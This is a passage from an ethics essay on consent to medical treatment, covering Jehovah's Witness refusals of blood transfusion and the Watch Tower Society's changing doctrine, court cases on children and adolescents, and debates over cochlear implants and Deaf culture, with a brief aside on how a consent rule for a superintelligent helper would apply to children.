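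The physician Osamu Muramoto argued from 1998 onwards that doctors should stop assuming these refusals are autonomous. He thought the Watch Tower Society, which directs the Witnesses, controlled what members could learn about the blood teaching and punished those who broke it. He wanted doctors to talk to each patient in private, tell her that some Witnesses did not think the Bible required the ban, and promise to keep her decision secret. He did not want them to transfuse anyone by force.

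Muramoto's best-known ally writes as "Lee Elder". He was a fourth-generation Witness, baptised at nine, who became an elder, one of the men who run a congregation. He told The Good Men Project that he took the false name while still serving, because he could have been expelled for telling other members that the blood policy was wrong. In 1997 he started a website against the policy, and other elders and some officials contacted him privately. Elder has also admitted that he kept carrying a card refusing blood for nearly three years after he stopped accepting the teaching. During that time the card did not express his wishes, which is the same doubt Shulman had raised about Malette's card.

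Donald Ridley replied for the Watch Tower Society that Witnesses refuse blood out of obedience to scripture and their own consciences, and that Muramoto had misrepresented how congregations work and presented a religious disagreement as a problem in medical ethics. Ridley also dismissed the idea of "mind control" by religious groups as having no scientific basis.

Neither side was neutral, and both relied heavily on the organisation's publications and the testimony of people who agreed with them. Still, Ridley's last point seems right as far as it goes. Anyone who alleges mind control can explain away whatever the patient says, including her denial that anyone is controlling her. The complaint about expulsion is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on a theory of the mind. A Witness who accepted red cells in 2020 knew she risked losing her family.

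Even so, a threat can exist without being the reason someone acts. Most people who don't steal still wouldn't if theft were legal. In 2012, a doctor told Alex Ball, a 58-year-old Witness in England, that he would not survive chemotherapy for blood cancer without a transfusion. According to a BBC report carried in Spanish by Acento (2026), Ball found an American doctor who could raise his red cell count without donated blood. His British doctor agreed to try this, and it worked. Ball's religion now leaves the choice to him, but he says he would make the same decision again.

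Officials have sometimes investigated after a death whether a refusal was the person's own. Éloïse Dupuis, a 27-year-old Jehovah's Witness in Quebec, died in October 2016 after losing blood in a caesarean section. The coroner, Luc Malouin, concluded that her choice to refuse a transfusion had been free and fully informed, according to BioEdge's *Jehovah Witness woman in Quebec freely chose not to have transfusion*. In BBC News' *I was pressured into refusing a blood transfusion aged 11*, however, a former Witness named Jones recalls being ready to die. She was a child, so her case cannot show how freely adults decide, but some adult Witnesses learned to refuse blood at that age.

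Muramoto's private conversation is a better answer than ignoring every refusal made under threat of expulsion, which would take the right to refuse away from people like Ball. It takes the hospital little effort and gives a patient who is refusing only out of fear a chance to say so. It does less for someone who fears her congregation will find out anyway, and nothing for someone who arrives unconscious, carrying a card that refuses treatment.

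### How the teaching on blood changed

The Jehovah's Witnesses' ban on blood transfusion dates from 1945, eight years after the first hospital blood bank opened in the United States. According to *Orthopaedic Trauma Management in the Jehovah's Witness Population*, their magazine, the *Watchtower*, based the ban on four passages of the Bible. Three, from Genesis, Leviticus and Deuteronomy, forbid eating blood, and the fourth, from Acts, commands believers to abstain from it. In 1951 the magazine compared transfusion to feeding a patient sugar solution through a vein, in order to bring a medical procedure under rules about food. But a transfusion does not nourish anyone, and the organisation later relaxed the blanket ban in stages.

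Much of this movement concerned fractions, which are substances that manufacturers extract from a component of blood, such as the protein albumin from plasma. Elder recounts that the organisation reversed itself several times on plasma fractions in the 1950s, and by the 1980s allowed them all. In 2000 it also allowed fractions of red cells, white cells and platelets. A Witness could now accept haemoglobin, but not the red cells that contain it. Elder's group had asked why members could accept albumin but not platelets, although albumin makes up more of the blood.

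In 2000, the organisation also changed how it dealt with members who broke the rule. *Jehovah's Witnesses and Their Compliance with Regulations on Smoking and Blood Treatment* explains that it would no longer take disciplinary action against a member who willingly accepted a transfusion and did not regret it, and that some people misread this as permission. Critics saw little difference in practice, because the organisation now regarded such a member as having left by her own act, and other members would still shun her.

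Jehovah's Witnesses took longer to allow members to store their own blood before surgery. In 2000 the *Watchtower* rejected the practice because it "conflicts with God's law". Elder claims that the leaders were about to allow it in 2001, and had already printed and shipped new refusal forms, but changed their minds and withdrew them. This claim rests on his account of unreleased documents. The organisation's leaders, called the Governing Body, allowed the practice on 20 March 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that one of them, Gerrit Lösch, gave as a reason that "the Bible does not comment" on the medical use of a person's own blood. Critics immediately pointed out that the Bible does not comment on transfusions from other people either.

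Six months later, on 18 September, the Governing Body itself announced that red cells, white cells, plasma and platelets were matters for each member's conscience, by the same reasoning that the Bible does not mention them either. A spokesman for Jehovah's Witnesses, Paul Gillies, said that congregations "do not involve themselves" in such decisions. If they keep to that, a member who accepts red cells no longer risks expulsion.

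Whole blood is still forbidden, but doctors have rarely used it for decades. Most transfusions supply only the component that the patient lacks, so the remaining ban affects far fewer treatments than the part that was lifted. Rafael Escandon and Ian Wolfe, writing in Bioethics Today, warn against overstating the change, since the Witnesses have not abandoned their teaching on blood. They are right about the doctrine, but the change makes a great difference to a patient who is bleeding during surgery.

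The Governing Body withdrew the teaching and the threat of expulsion together, so the change will not by itself show how many past refusals were due to fear. If large numbers of Witnesses start accepting red cells, the old rule must have kept many of them from doing so. But a member who accepts red cells next year may have refused them before because she feared expulsion or because she believed what she was taught.

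### Isaac Valdez and Ela Pawlak

Isaac Valdez, a 26-year-old from a family in Waxahachie, Texas, had an epileptic seizure in his local library in August 2026. He fell and hit his head, which caused bleeding in his brain. He had been a Jehovah's Witness all his life and was carrying a card on which he refused transfusions, so doctors did not drain the fluid. Then he woke up, began to talk, and confirmed that he still refused blood. Soon afterwards he fell into a coma. A neurosurgeon told the family that only an emergency operation could save him, and that it required a transfusion. The family followed his wishes, and he died on 26 August when doctors withdrew life support.

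The Governing Body announced its second change 23 days later. Valdez's twin brother, Jacob, who had already left the religion, believes Isaac might be alive if the change had come sooner. According to Acento, Jacob wrote to prominent members of Isaac's congregation, asking them to consider their part in encouraging people to give up their lives for something that "was never God's will". Most did not answer. Gillies expressed sympathy for bereaved families but avoided the question of an apology. He said the ban had also saved lives, by sparing Witnesses from contaminated blood, and that some would have refused transfusions even under the new rule.

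Valdez might have been one of them. The news site Khaberni (2026) points out that nobody can be sure he would have decided differently, or that the components now left to conscience would have been enough for his operation. Since most transfusions use only components, they may well have been enough. It is also unclear how good his chances were, because a surgeon can call an operation the only hope without meaning that it would probably work.

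Ela Pawlak moved from Aberdeen to Poland in December 2022 to look after her mother, and a few months later doctors found that she had stomach cancer. They proposed removing part of her stomach, but she refused because the operation might involve a transfusion. Cotidianul (2026), a Romanian newspaper that drew on a BBC interview with her daughter Estera, reports that she asked her religious organisation about alternatives and received no plan. She had chemotherapy and drugs to raise her red cell count, but they did not stop the cancer. She died in 2024, aged 63.

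Estera, who was raised as a Witness and later left, says her mother wanted to live but saw the operation as a betrayal of God and felt she could not live with having broken his commandments. Estera gave this account while grieving and after the rule had changed, and a spokesman for the Witnesses declined to comment on a case he could not fully investigate. Her memory is not the only evidence of the refusal itself. The Messenger's *88-Year-Old Mother Travels 300 Miles to Be by Her Daughter's Side* reported in 2023, while Pawlak was alive, that she had refused because of her faith a transfusion needed for surgery.

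Dileep Lobo, a professor of surgery at the University of Nottingham, told the BBC that stage two stomach cancer cannot be cured without removing the tumour. This supports Estera's belief that her mother lost a chance of survival, but does not show that she would have survived, because stomach cancer often returns after surgery. It is also uncertain whether Pawlak would have accepted red cells if the choice had been hers, although she seems more likely to have accepted them than Ball.

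### Must a refusal rest on rational beliefs?

Valdez and Pawlak appear to have had capacity, and nothing suggests that they misunderstood the medicine. If their refusals were flawed, the flaw was probably their belief that God forbade the treatment.

The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Richard Momeyer argued in 1997 that consent should rest on rational beliefs as well as on information. They did not require the choice itself to be rational, so a man who understands exactly what smoking does to him may still choose to smoke. But people who act on false beliefs often fail to get what they want. True beliefs therefore help people govern their own lives, and thinking rationally makes true beliefs more likely. Doctors already give patients information to help them form true beliefs, and Savulescu and Momeyer concluded that doctors should also help patients reason better. They thought that many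 Witnesses reasoned badly about blood. Like Muramoto, they wanted doctors to argue with such patients rather than force treatment on them.

A later reply, *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy*, examines the scriptural and theological reasons that Witnesses give and disputes the claim that their beliefs are irrational. It also questions whether medicine should give up the traditional idea of informed consent. Lord Donaldson had already written in the English case *Re T* that a capable adult's reasons for refusing treatment may be "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent".

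The change of September 2026 only partly vindicates Savulescu and Momeyer. It suggests that the old belief about red cells was false by the organisation's own present reading of the Bible, but a false belief can still be rational. Someone who grew up among Witnesses and heard the same teaching from every adult she trusted had some reason to accept it, much as other people accept what they learn at school about the age of the Earth. Her reason was weaker if she could not safely read or discuss what critics said, so Muramoto's complaint about controlled information is also relevant to whether her belief was rational.

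### A refusal under a rule since withdrawn

The argument that Valdez and Pawlak decided autonomously is that their decisions should be judged by what they knew at the time. A patient who turned down a drug in 2015 because the best trials showed that it was dangerous made her own decision, even if later trials cleared the drug. Valdez had lived by his religion since childhood, and he repeated his refusal when he woke in hospital. If he trusted the Governing Body to interpret the Bible, that trust was part of the life he had chosen. Similarly, if a monk keeps a hard fast for forty years and a new abbot then abolishes it, the fasting was still the monk's own choice.

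The opposite argument starts from what the person wanted. As her daughter tells it, Pawlak wanted to live and to be faithful to God, and she refused surgery because she thought she could not do both. But the Bible has not changed since 2023. If it leaves red cells to conscience now, it did so then, and she could have had her operation without being unfaithful. Mill's traveller walks onto a damaged bridge because he does not know about the damage. On this argument, Pawlak made the reverse mistake, refusing an operation she could have accepted because people she trusted had told her that her faith ruled it out. Neither of them gets what they want, so it seems strange to call either choice self-government.

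A defender can answer that Pawlak might have cared about obeying the Governing Body for its own sake, and not only as a guide to what God wanted. Her refusal would then have achieved its purpose, whatever the leaders decided later. The monk may well think this way about his abbot, but it does not fit Estera's description of her mother, who spoke of God's commandments and not the organisation's. For someone who followed the rule because she believed it was God's, the mistake about the rule was central to her decision, and the refusal was less autonomous than it looked.

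Her doctors still had to respect her refusal. The mistake concerned God's will, which no hospital could check, and in 2023 they could not have known that her leaders would change their minds. Valdez's doctors could not have known either, three weeks before the announcement. If they had transfused him on the guess that he would soon be free to accept, they would have been acting on predicted consent, even though he had told his family while awake that he refused transfusion.

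The doctors could still have asked whether the patient would accept red cells if their religion left the choice to them. Ball would say no, but Pawlak might have said yes. That answer would not have entitled anyone to operate, because she was still refusing under the rule as she understood it. Her doctors would have learned, however, that she wanted the treatment and that only the rule kept her from accepting it. They could then have made sure she knew that some Witnesses read the Bible differently, and asked her again if the teaching changed. Since September 2026, a patient who answers yes can have the red cells.

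## When parents refuse treatment for a child

Valdez and Pawlak refused blood for themselves. A baby can't accept or refuse treatment, so her parents normally decide for her, and their refusal on her behalf is called a surrogate refusal. Courts that would let parents refuse blood for themselves regularly overrule them when the patient is their child.

In a typical case from June 2026, doctors in Ireland gave a baby a blood transfusion after a High Court ruling, despite the mother's religious objections (The Irish Times, *Baby given blood transfusion despite mother's objections on religious grounds*, 2026). The court heard that religious views deserve "utmost respect" but should not prevent life-saving treatment. The judge later noted that the baby was recovering well.

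Parents who refuse treatment for a child do not always oppose a court authorising it. In *Petitions of (First) Greater Glasgow Health Board*, Lord Braid (2026) authorised blood for two Scottish children of Jehovah's Witnesses. One was a 13-year-old boy with severe autism and an aggressive brain cancer, whose treatment would probably make him anaemic. The other was a three-year-old with sickle cell disease who needed kidney surgery. Both sets of parents refused to consent to blood, but neither opposed the health board's request. Lord Braid saw "at least a hint" that they expected the court to consent so that their child would not die. The parents in an English case, *An NHS Trust v C NHS Trust & Ors*, also felt unable to agree to the full treatment but said they would respect the court's decision. A court order may be a relief to such parents, because their child can have the blood without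 their approval.

### Why a parent's refusal counts for less

Most of the reasons for protecting Malette's refusal do not apply when a parent refuses treatment for a child, because the parent is making a decision about someone else's body and life. The trial judge in Malette's case pointed out that people may honour a martyr who dies for her faith. Few would honour someone for giving up another person's life in the same cause.

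Parents can answer that they already make most of a child's important decisions, including where she lives and what religion she learns. Witness parents have defended their refusals by appealing to religious freedom and their right to raise children as they see fit, according to *Children of Jehovah's Witnesses and adolescent Jehovah's Witnesses*.

The US Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944). The state had convicted a woman under its child labour laws for letting her nine-year-old niece, who was in her care, sell religious tracts on the street. The Court upheld the conviction, writing that parents "may be free to become martyrs themselves" but may not make martyrs of children too young to choose. It also remarked that religious freedom does not include a liberty to expose a child to ill health or death. The Court did not need that remark to decide the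 case, but later judges relied on it when Witness parents refused blood for their children.

In the 1960s Jehovah's Witnesses in Washington State sued judges, doctors and hospitals to stop them from transfusing their children. In *Jehovah's Witnesses in State of Wash. v. King County Hosp.*, three federal judges, Hamley, Lindberg and Béeks (1967), considered the cases of ten children, including newborns with a blood disease, a child with severe burns and a boy hurt in a car accident. State judges had made each child a ward of the court, often in a hurry. One family had an hour's notice of the hearing, and doctors transfused another child before her hearing was over. Hamley and colleagues held that *Prince* bound them and dismissed the suit. The US Supreme Court, in *Jehovah's Witnesses in the State of Washington v. King County Hospital* (1968), affirmed this in one sentence that cited *Prince*,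 though two justices would have heard argument first.

Doctors transfused only five of the ten children. The boy from the car accident, Jeffrey Elam, recovered without a transfusion. But his doctors had at first declined to operate unless they could transfuse him if necessary, so the order probably helped him by getting the surgery started.

The Washington law applied to children who were "grossly and wilfully neglected" as to medical care. That is a harsh description of parents who had agreed to everything except blood, and Hamley and colleagues wondered whether it fitted. In the Scottish case, Braid did not need to accuse the parents of neglect, because the court gave the missing consent itself, acting in effect as "a third parent". He described the parents as loving, and thought it would be counter-intuitive to take children out of their care just so that somebody could consent to a medical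 procedure.

### Best interests and the harm threshold

Judges in these cases usually ask what is in the child's best interests. They compare her prospects with and without the treatment, starting from a strong presumption that it is better for her to stay alive. Her parents' religion counts, but it does not have special weight.

The American paediatrician Douglas Diekema argued in 2004 that the best-interests standard is a poor guide to when the state should overrule parents. Parents often do less than the best for one child, for example because they have others to look after, and few people think a court should step in each time. Under the harm threshold Diekema proposed instead, the state should intervene only if the parents' refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm. He also required, among other conditions, that the treatment is known to work, that nothing more acceptable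 to the parents would prevent the harm, and that most parents would find the intervention reasonable.

Suppose a four-year-old is bleeding heavily after a fall. She will die without a transfusion and has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with one. Treatment is plainly in her best interests, and refusing it would do her serious harm, so a judge would order it under either standard.

Suppose her injuries are worse and the transfusion gives her only a 20 per cent chance of survival. If the only burdens are a needle and a few days in hospital, it is still in her best interests, since she will certainly die without it. Refusing it probably meets the harm threshold too, because a one-in-five chance of a whole life is a great deal to lose. But suppose the blood is needed to support months of painful chemotherapy, and the 20 per cent is her chance of surviving the cancer. A judge who considers only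 her best interests has to decide whether that chance is worth the suffering, and must order the treatment if he thinks it is, even by a small margin. Under Diekema's test he would probably leave the decision to her parents, since reasonable parents could decide either way. The two standards therefore give different results more because of the burdens of treatment than because of the lower chance of success.

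They also differ when a treatment is useful but not urgent. The third child in Braid's judgment was a ten-year-old girl whose dog had bitten her, breaking her wrist and leaving an open wound. She had never been vaccinated, and her doctors wanted to give her a tetanus vaccine and an injection of antibodies immediately. Her parents, whose objections were not religious, thought the risk was low because the dog had not been eating dirt or manure, and they feared that the vaccine might harm her. Nobody could say how likely tetanus was, but it kills about one patient in ten even with medical care. Braid ordered both injections because the risk was more than negligible and the harm would be grave. Tetanus does not spread from person to person, so the order protected only the girl.

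The health board had first asked for two more doses, a month apart, to give her longer protection. The girl's lawyer objected that they were not urgent, and the board dropped the request. Braid agreed with the lawyer and wrote that the court may intervene only in urgent situations, and may not impose whatever doctors think best for a child against her parents' wishes.

The extra doses would very probably have been good for the girl, so a judge applying the best-interests standard alone would have had reason to order them. Braid used something closer to Diekema's threshold to decide whether to overrule the girl's parents, and considered her interests in deciding which injections to authorise. This seems a sensible way to combine the two standards, though without the later doses the girl may be as vulnerable to her next dirty wound as she was to this one.

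### The right to an open future

Joel Feinberg gave the best-known philosophical argument for protecting children from their parents' choices. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), he pointed out that children have some rights they cannot use yet, such as the right to choose a religion, and that adults have to keep these rights safe until the child grows up. A parent can violate such a right years in advance by making sure the child never gets to use it. On this view, a transfusion lets the daughter of Jehovah's Witnesses live long enough to decide for herself whether to be one.

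The obvious objection is that every upbringing closes some options. A girl who spends her childhood practicing the piano will probably never be an Olympic gymnast, and a boy who grows up without religion may find it hard to become a monk. The philosopher Claudia Mills argued in 2003 that parents cannot keep all of a child's options open and should not try, because a child who sampled everything would miss the benefits of committing deeply to something. The objection also applies to Feinberg's own example of Amish parents who wanted to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Two more years of school would have opened some careers to the children, but might have made it harder for them to remain Amish.

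This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use Feinberg's right to settle how much schooling a child needs. It matters much less for blood transfusions. The Amish child loses only some possible lives, whereas a child who dies loses all of them, so we can see that she ought to have a future without knowing how open it should be.

A Witness parent may reply that the transfusion closes off the most important option. The Washington parents believed that it could do permanent spiritual harm to their child and themselves. A court cannot test that belief. But a child who receives blood can still grow up to be a devout Witness, and many people would doubt that God punishes her for a transfusion that a judge ordered when she was three.

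### Adolescents who refuse for themselves

Unlike a three-year-old, who has no religious convictions for a judge to override, a 15-year-old may have held hers for years and may refuse a blood transfusion for the same reasons as an adult.

In 1990 the English judge Alan Ward heard *Re E*, the case of a 15-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukaemia. The boy and his parents refused a transfusion, and there was a strong risk that he would die without it. Ward visited him in hospital and found him intelligent, but thought he did not grasp how he would die or how much he and his family would suffer. Ward authorised the transfusion. In *Re J (Blood Transfusion)*, Mr Justice Cobb (2024) quotes Ward's remark that a court should be "very slow to allow an infant to martyr himself" (in law, an infant is anyone under 18). Lawyers who later wrote about *Re E* report that the boy refused blood again as an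 adult and died.

The order gave him about two years in which he could have changed his mind, and in the end he made the decision as an adult. But he spent those years receiving treatment that he believed God had forbidden.

Ward doubted that the boy understood what he was choosing, but three psychiatrists in Winnipeg found another Witness, A.C., capable of deciding. She was 14 years and 10 months old and bleeding internally from Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, and she had signed an advance refusal some months earlier. A judge assumed that the psychiatrists were right and still ordered transfusions. Manitoba law let him order whatever was best for a patient under 16. If she had been 16 or older, her own decision would normally have stood.

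The Supreme Court of Canada, in *A.C. v. Manitoba (Director of Child and Family Services)* (2009), upheld the law by six votes to one. Four of the six in the majority held that a judge must give a patient's views more weight as she matures, and should examine her maturity more closely when more is at stake and respect her decision if satisfied that she is mature enough. The other two thought age was a reasonable stand-in for independence, because young adolescents are open to subtle pressure and nobody can assess maturity thoroughly in an emergency. Justice Binnie dissented, arguing that the state may take over a young person's decision on the grounds that she is too immature to make it, and loses that justification once she shows she is mature enough.

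Binnie's reasoning is hard to fault if someone has reliably established that the patient is mature. The risk of a rushed assessment is a good reason to check carefully, but it cannot justify overriding a patient whose maturity is clear. A better argument for treating A.C. differently from Malette is that a 14-year-old will have full authority over her own treatment within a few years. She therefore loses less by waiting, and she is at an age when people often change their beliefs. The hard paternalist wanted to override one of Malette's decisions so that she could make others later, but under that approach the law would never have let her make that decision for herself.

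This argument is weaker for someone who is almost an adult. In England, 16- and 17-year-olds can consent to treatment and their parents cannot veto it, but a court can still override their refusal. University Hospital Southampton's *Overruling the capacitous refusal of blood* calls this a paradox. Granet's *Jehovah's Witnesses and blood transfusions for 16- and 17-year-olds* (2021) admits that the cutoff at 18 can seem arbitrary when a patient is days away from that birthday. Defenders of the cutoff can cite the ethicist Dominic Wilkinson's point that letting young people refuse life-saving treatment amounts to giving them a right to die.

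The English Court of Appeal considered two such patients in 2021. E, a girl of 16, needed her appendix out, and F, a boy of 17, had torn his spleen in a motorcycle accident. Both were capable Witnesses who refused blood. Judges had authorised transfusions in case of an emergency, though neither patient had needed one. Their lawyers argued that the risk of serious bleeding was remote. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *E & F (Minors)* (2021), the court replied that "risk" can mean either how likely something is or how bad it would be. It dismissed both appeals, saying that a court must weigh the preservation of life against personal autonomy, with no presumption in favour of the young person's decision.

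Cobb reached the opposite result in 2024 for J, a 17-year-old apprentice electrician who needed keyhole surgery to clear a blockage near his kidney. His surgeon had done more than 190 similar operations and could not remember transfusing anyone. A second surgeon agreed that J was extremely unlikely to need blood, but did not want to stand in the operating theatre "watching a child die" when he could do something about it. J told the court that he would feel "violated" if he woke up to find he had been given blood. Cobb concluded that respecting J's refusal was in his best interests, because a forced transfusion might save his life but would leave him much less able to enjoy it. The operation went well.

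Risk alone does not easily explain why J won and E lost, since severe bleeding was very unlikely in both cases. J was nearly a year older. He also had time to travel to London and give evidence at a planned hearing, whereas a judge heard E's case on the day the hospital applied. Cobb called his own decision "extremely finely balanced", and another judge might well have decided differently.

In *Petition of a Scottish Health Board*, Lady Tait (2025) ruled in Edinburgh on the case of a 14-year-old Jehovah's Witness about to have a procedure that always causes some blood loss but very rarely requires a transfusion. The girl had researched her decision thoroughly and did not want blood. She accepted that the court would probably overrule her, but asked that a transfusion be a last resort, and her doctors agreed. Scottish law lets a patient under 16 consent to treatment if her doctor thinks she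 understands it, and Tait accepted that this includes the capacity to refuse. Tait nevertheless authorised a transfusion at any time up to 14 days after the procedure, if doctors thought it necessary to prevent death or serious harm.

She had refused four blood components, and less than ten months later the Governing Body left the same four to each member's conscience. If she had bled to death in December 2025, her family would have been in much the same position as Valdez's. Tait could not have foreseen the change, so it does not prove her right. But it illustrates why postponing a fatal decision is useful for someone so young, whose religion may change its teaching even if her own faith does not.

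### Who would agree for a child?

Young children can't consent to help, so a strict rule that a superintelligence may help only people who consent would stop it from curing them, even if their parents asked it to. Hardly anyone would want that. Supporters of the rule therefore have to let someone else consent for the child and decide what happens when that person refuses.

The transfusion cases are strong evidence against giving parents the final word, because adults who may refuse treatment for themselves could then refuse it for their children too, and some of those children would die. But letting the helper treat a child whenever it judges this best for her would leave parents with little say, since a very capable helper could probably improve on almost everything they do, from meals to schooling. Braid's refusal to go beyond the urgent injections suggests a position in between, in which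 parents decide unless their choice exposes the child to serious harm. People could still disagree about what counts as harm, as when Deaf parents decline a cochlear implant for a deaf child.

It also matters who overrules the parents. The Scottish doctors applied to a court rather than overruling the parents themselves, and the court appointed a separate lawyer to speak for each child. Under Scottish law, the court's authorisation had the same legal effect as a parent's consent, even for the 14-year-old who had refused blood herself. With similar authorisation, a superintelligence could follow a rule of consent to the letter while treating children whose parents had refused and adolescents who had refused for themselves. How much the rule protected them would depend on who could consent on their behalf and whether that person was independent of the superintelligence.

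## When people deny that the treatment is a benefit

Many Deaf parents who decline a cochlear implant for a child do not think anything is wrong with her. Proof that the implant works does not settle their disagreement with the doctor, because they can accept that it would let her hear and still deny that hearing would improve her life.

### What an implant restores

A hearing aid only makes sounds louder, which is little use to someone whose inner ear cannot turn sound into nerve signals. A cochlear implant does this electrically. *Hearing the Deaf* (Ouellette, 2011) describes an implant made up of a microphone outside the ear, a processor, a transmitter, and a receiver that a surgeon embeds in the skull. The receiver turns the processed sound into electrical impulses and passes them to the auditory nerve.

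These impulses carry much less detail than the signals from a healthy ear. A man who goes deaf at fifty can use his memory of speech to fill in some of what is missing, but a child born deaf has no such memory and needs years of training to learn what the impulses mean. Results vary greatly between children, and the operation can injure the facial nerve, lead to meningitis or destroy any hearing the child has left. The child is also as deaf as before when the outer part is taken off for sleep.

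### How the National Association of the Deaf changed its position

In 1880 an international congress of teachers in Milan resolved that deaf children should learn through speech instead of sign. Schools in many countries suppressed sign languages for generations, but the languages survived. Sparrow (2005) points out in *Defending Deaf Culture* that each has its own vocabulary and grammar. Deaf people also have their own schools, clubs and sporting competitions, and someone who grew up among Deaf people may see herself as part of a language minority. Roslyn Rosen, a former president of the National Association of the Deaf, the leading American organisation of Deaf people, said she was happy as she was and did not want to be "fixed". She asked whether a black person would have operations to become white.

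In June 1990 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a cochlear implant for children aged two to seventeen, based on evidence from 200 children. The National Association of the Deaf, in *Cochlear Implants in Children* (1991), deplored the decision. It saw no evidence that implants helped children deaf from an early age to understand speech, learn English or do better at school. It complained that the FDA had formally consulted doctors, manufacturers and parents but no Deaf organisations. It also objected to performing invasive surgery on children when the surgery was not life-saving and most adults who had grown up deaf declined it for themselves. The association asked the FDA to withdraw its approval, and hospitals to refuse to operate on these children.

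The scientific complaint was largely fair at the time. Karen Kirk, who studied children with implants, later told a teleconference of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that the earliest results had been very modest. Children could pick up the rhythm of speech and some vowels, but could understand little by listening alone. By the time she spoke, the devices were much better and surgeons were implanting them in 12-month-old children.

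By 2000 the association had also changed its position, from asking the authorities to stop parents to asking that parents be better informed. CDC's *Early Hearing Detection and Intervention* (2001), a transcript of the teleconference, includes the association's statement from that year. In it, the association respected parents' right to choose implants, but described the implant as a tool and "not a cure for deafness", and held that parents of children born deaf still had a reasonable basis for declining. Its main complaint was now that parents took advice almost entirely from doctors, who understood the medical side of deafness but not the lives of Deaf people. The Canadian Association of the Deaf likewise does not object to deaf adults choosing implants for themselves, and focuses on what happens to children.

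### What happens to implanted children

John Niparko and colleagues published the best-known American study of children with cochlear implants in 2010. For three years, they followed 188 children at six centres who had received implants before the age of five, along with 97 hearing children. On a standard test, the implanted children's understanding of spoken language improved by 10.4 points a year, compared with the 5.4 points predicted from their scores before surgery. Their speech improved by 8.4 points a year, compared with a predicted 5.8. Children who received implants younger improved faster, but the group was still behind the hearing children after three years. The study had no comparison group of deaf children without implants, so its estimate of the benefit depends on the accuracy of the predictions. Children also progressed faster if their families were wealthier or their parents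 interacted well with them, and those differences can't be attributed to the implant.

Audiologists have often advised families to use only speech after a child receives a cochlear implant. A 2017 study by Ann Geers and colleagues seems to support this advice. Among 97 implanted children, more than 70 per cent of those whose families had never signed had age-appropriate spoken language by late elementary school, compared with 39 per cent of those whose families had signed for at least three years. But hearing parents may keep signing because their child is struggling with speech, and parents who are still learning to sign seldom do so fluently. In 2014, Kathryn Davidson and colleagues avoided the second problem by studying five implanted children who had seen fluent sign language from birth because their parents were Deaf. The children's English scores were comparable to those of hearing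 children with Deaf parents. Five children are too few to prove much, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that signing itself holds back speech.

A child whose implant works badly, and to whom nobody signs, may start school without a full language, and the damage can be lasting. In 2002, Rachel Mayberry and colleagues tested deaf adults who had all learned American Sign Language at school age. Those who had spoken a language before going deaf used American Sign Language far better than those who were born deaf and had little language in early childhood. Early sign language helped too, since deaf adults who had signed from infancy later did well in English.

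This research suggests that missing out on language does more harm than missing out on sound. A refusal by fluent signers is therefore much less worrying than one by hearing parents who don't intend to learn to sign. The National Association of the Deaf's *Implications of Language Deprivation* now calls for every deaf child to have access to a full language from birth, and cites an estimate that perhaps 70 per cent of deaf children are deprived of one. That estimate comes from a university magazine and may well be too high, but the problem would be serious even at half that rate.

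### The argument from culture

Some critics would oppose implants for children even if they worked perfectly. The psychologist Harlan Lane, who led the task force behind the 1991 statement, developed this view with Michael Grodin. Lane and Grodin (1997), in *Ethical issues in cochlear implant surgery*, treat the people they call the "DEAF-WORLD" as a linguistic and cultural minority. Together with the 1991 statement, their case comes to this:

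1. Deaf people who sign are a cultural minority.
2. A child born deaf belongs to that minority, or naturally would.
3. It is wrong to alter a child's body so that she will belong to the majority, even if this would spare her the burdens of being in a minority.
4. So it is wrong to give her an implant.

The first premise is the easiest to accept, since a shared language, history and institutions are most of what makes any group a culture. The second is much weaker. In *Cochlear Implants and the Claims of Culture*, Davis (1997) replied to Lane and Grodin that physical characteristics do not make anyone a member of a culture. She concluded that hearing parents who choose an implant for a deaf child are not at fault, even if deafness is a culture and not a disability.

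Around nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, so if Davis is right, the argument fails for most of them. A newborn has no language yet, and a deaf baby in a hearing family has no more connection to sign language than her hearing sister does. Lane's side can answer that she could learn sign more easily than any other language, so she would be most at home in the Deaf community. That is a good reason for her parents to learn to sign, but it does not make her a member already. Sparrow, who is sympathetic to Deaf culture, calls such children only potential members.

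Davis's objection does not work against Deaf parents, because their baby is born into their culture as much as any child is born into her parents' culture. But she need not leave that culture if she can hear. The philosopher Neil Levy discussed a Deaf couple who had sought a deaf sperm donor in order to have a deaf child. He thought they had made a mistake but deserved compassion, and he pointed out that hearing children of Deaf parents can grow up at home in both the Deaf and hearing worlds. A child with a successful implant whose parents sign to her could have a similar advantage.

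In another 2002 paper, Levy gave some support to the claims that deafness is not a disability and that trying to cure it insults Deaf people. He thought the case against implants rested mainly on the further claim that they would end Deaf culture. This is a real possibility, because a culture whose members mostly have hearing parents cannot rely on families to pass it on, and every child who grows up without signing leaves Deaf people with fewer others to talk to in their first language. Levy thought the loss would be sad but the children would gain a wider range of choices. That seems right as far as the children are concerned, since nobody has a duty to go without hearing to keep a community large enough.

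Sparrow argues that different views of what culture does for people lead to different conclusions about the rights of Deaf parents and about whether the public should pay for implant research, and he reaches no single verdict. He also admits that a child whose Deaf parents refuse an implant is unlikely ever to learn the majority's spoken language, which may close off much of the wider society to her. Joel Feinberg's right to an open future counts against such a refusal, though less than against one that would kill the child.

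### Mere difference or disadvantage?

Rosen's comparison with race supports the third premise. Lightening a black child's skin to spare her from racism is plainly wrong, because the fault lies with the racists. Whether deafness is similar depends on how much of its disadvantage comes from other people.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends the similarity in *The Minority Body* (2016). She argues that physical disability is a "mere difference", which can be bad in particular ways but does not by itself make a person's life worse overall. Barnes can call a deaf woman's inability to hear music a loss, just as a man's inability to bear children is a loss, but nobody concludes from the latter that men are worse off overall. Deafness can also bring goods of its own, including a language and a community.

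Julian Savulescu and Guy Kahane proposed a rival account in 2009. They define a disability as a stable trait that significantly reduces a person's wellbeing in her circumstances, leaving aside any reduction that prejudice causes. On this account, a deaf person could be disabled in a town where nobody signs but not in one where everyone does.

On Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, hereditary deafness was common and hearing people learned to sign. Ouellette reports that deaf islanders did as well as their neighbours in work and social life, and tended to do better at school. The state paid for deaf children to attend a special school, which helps explain the school results. Still, the island shows that much of the disadvantage deaf people face elsewhere comes from other people's inability to sign.

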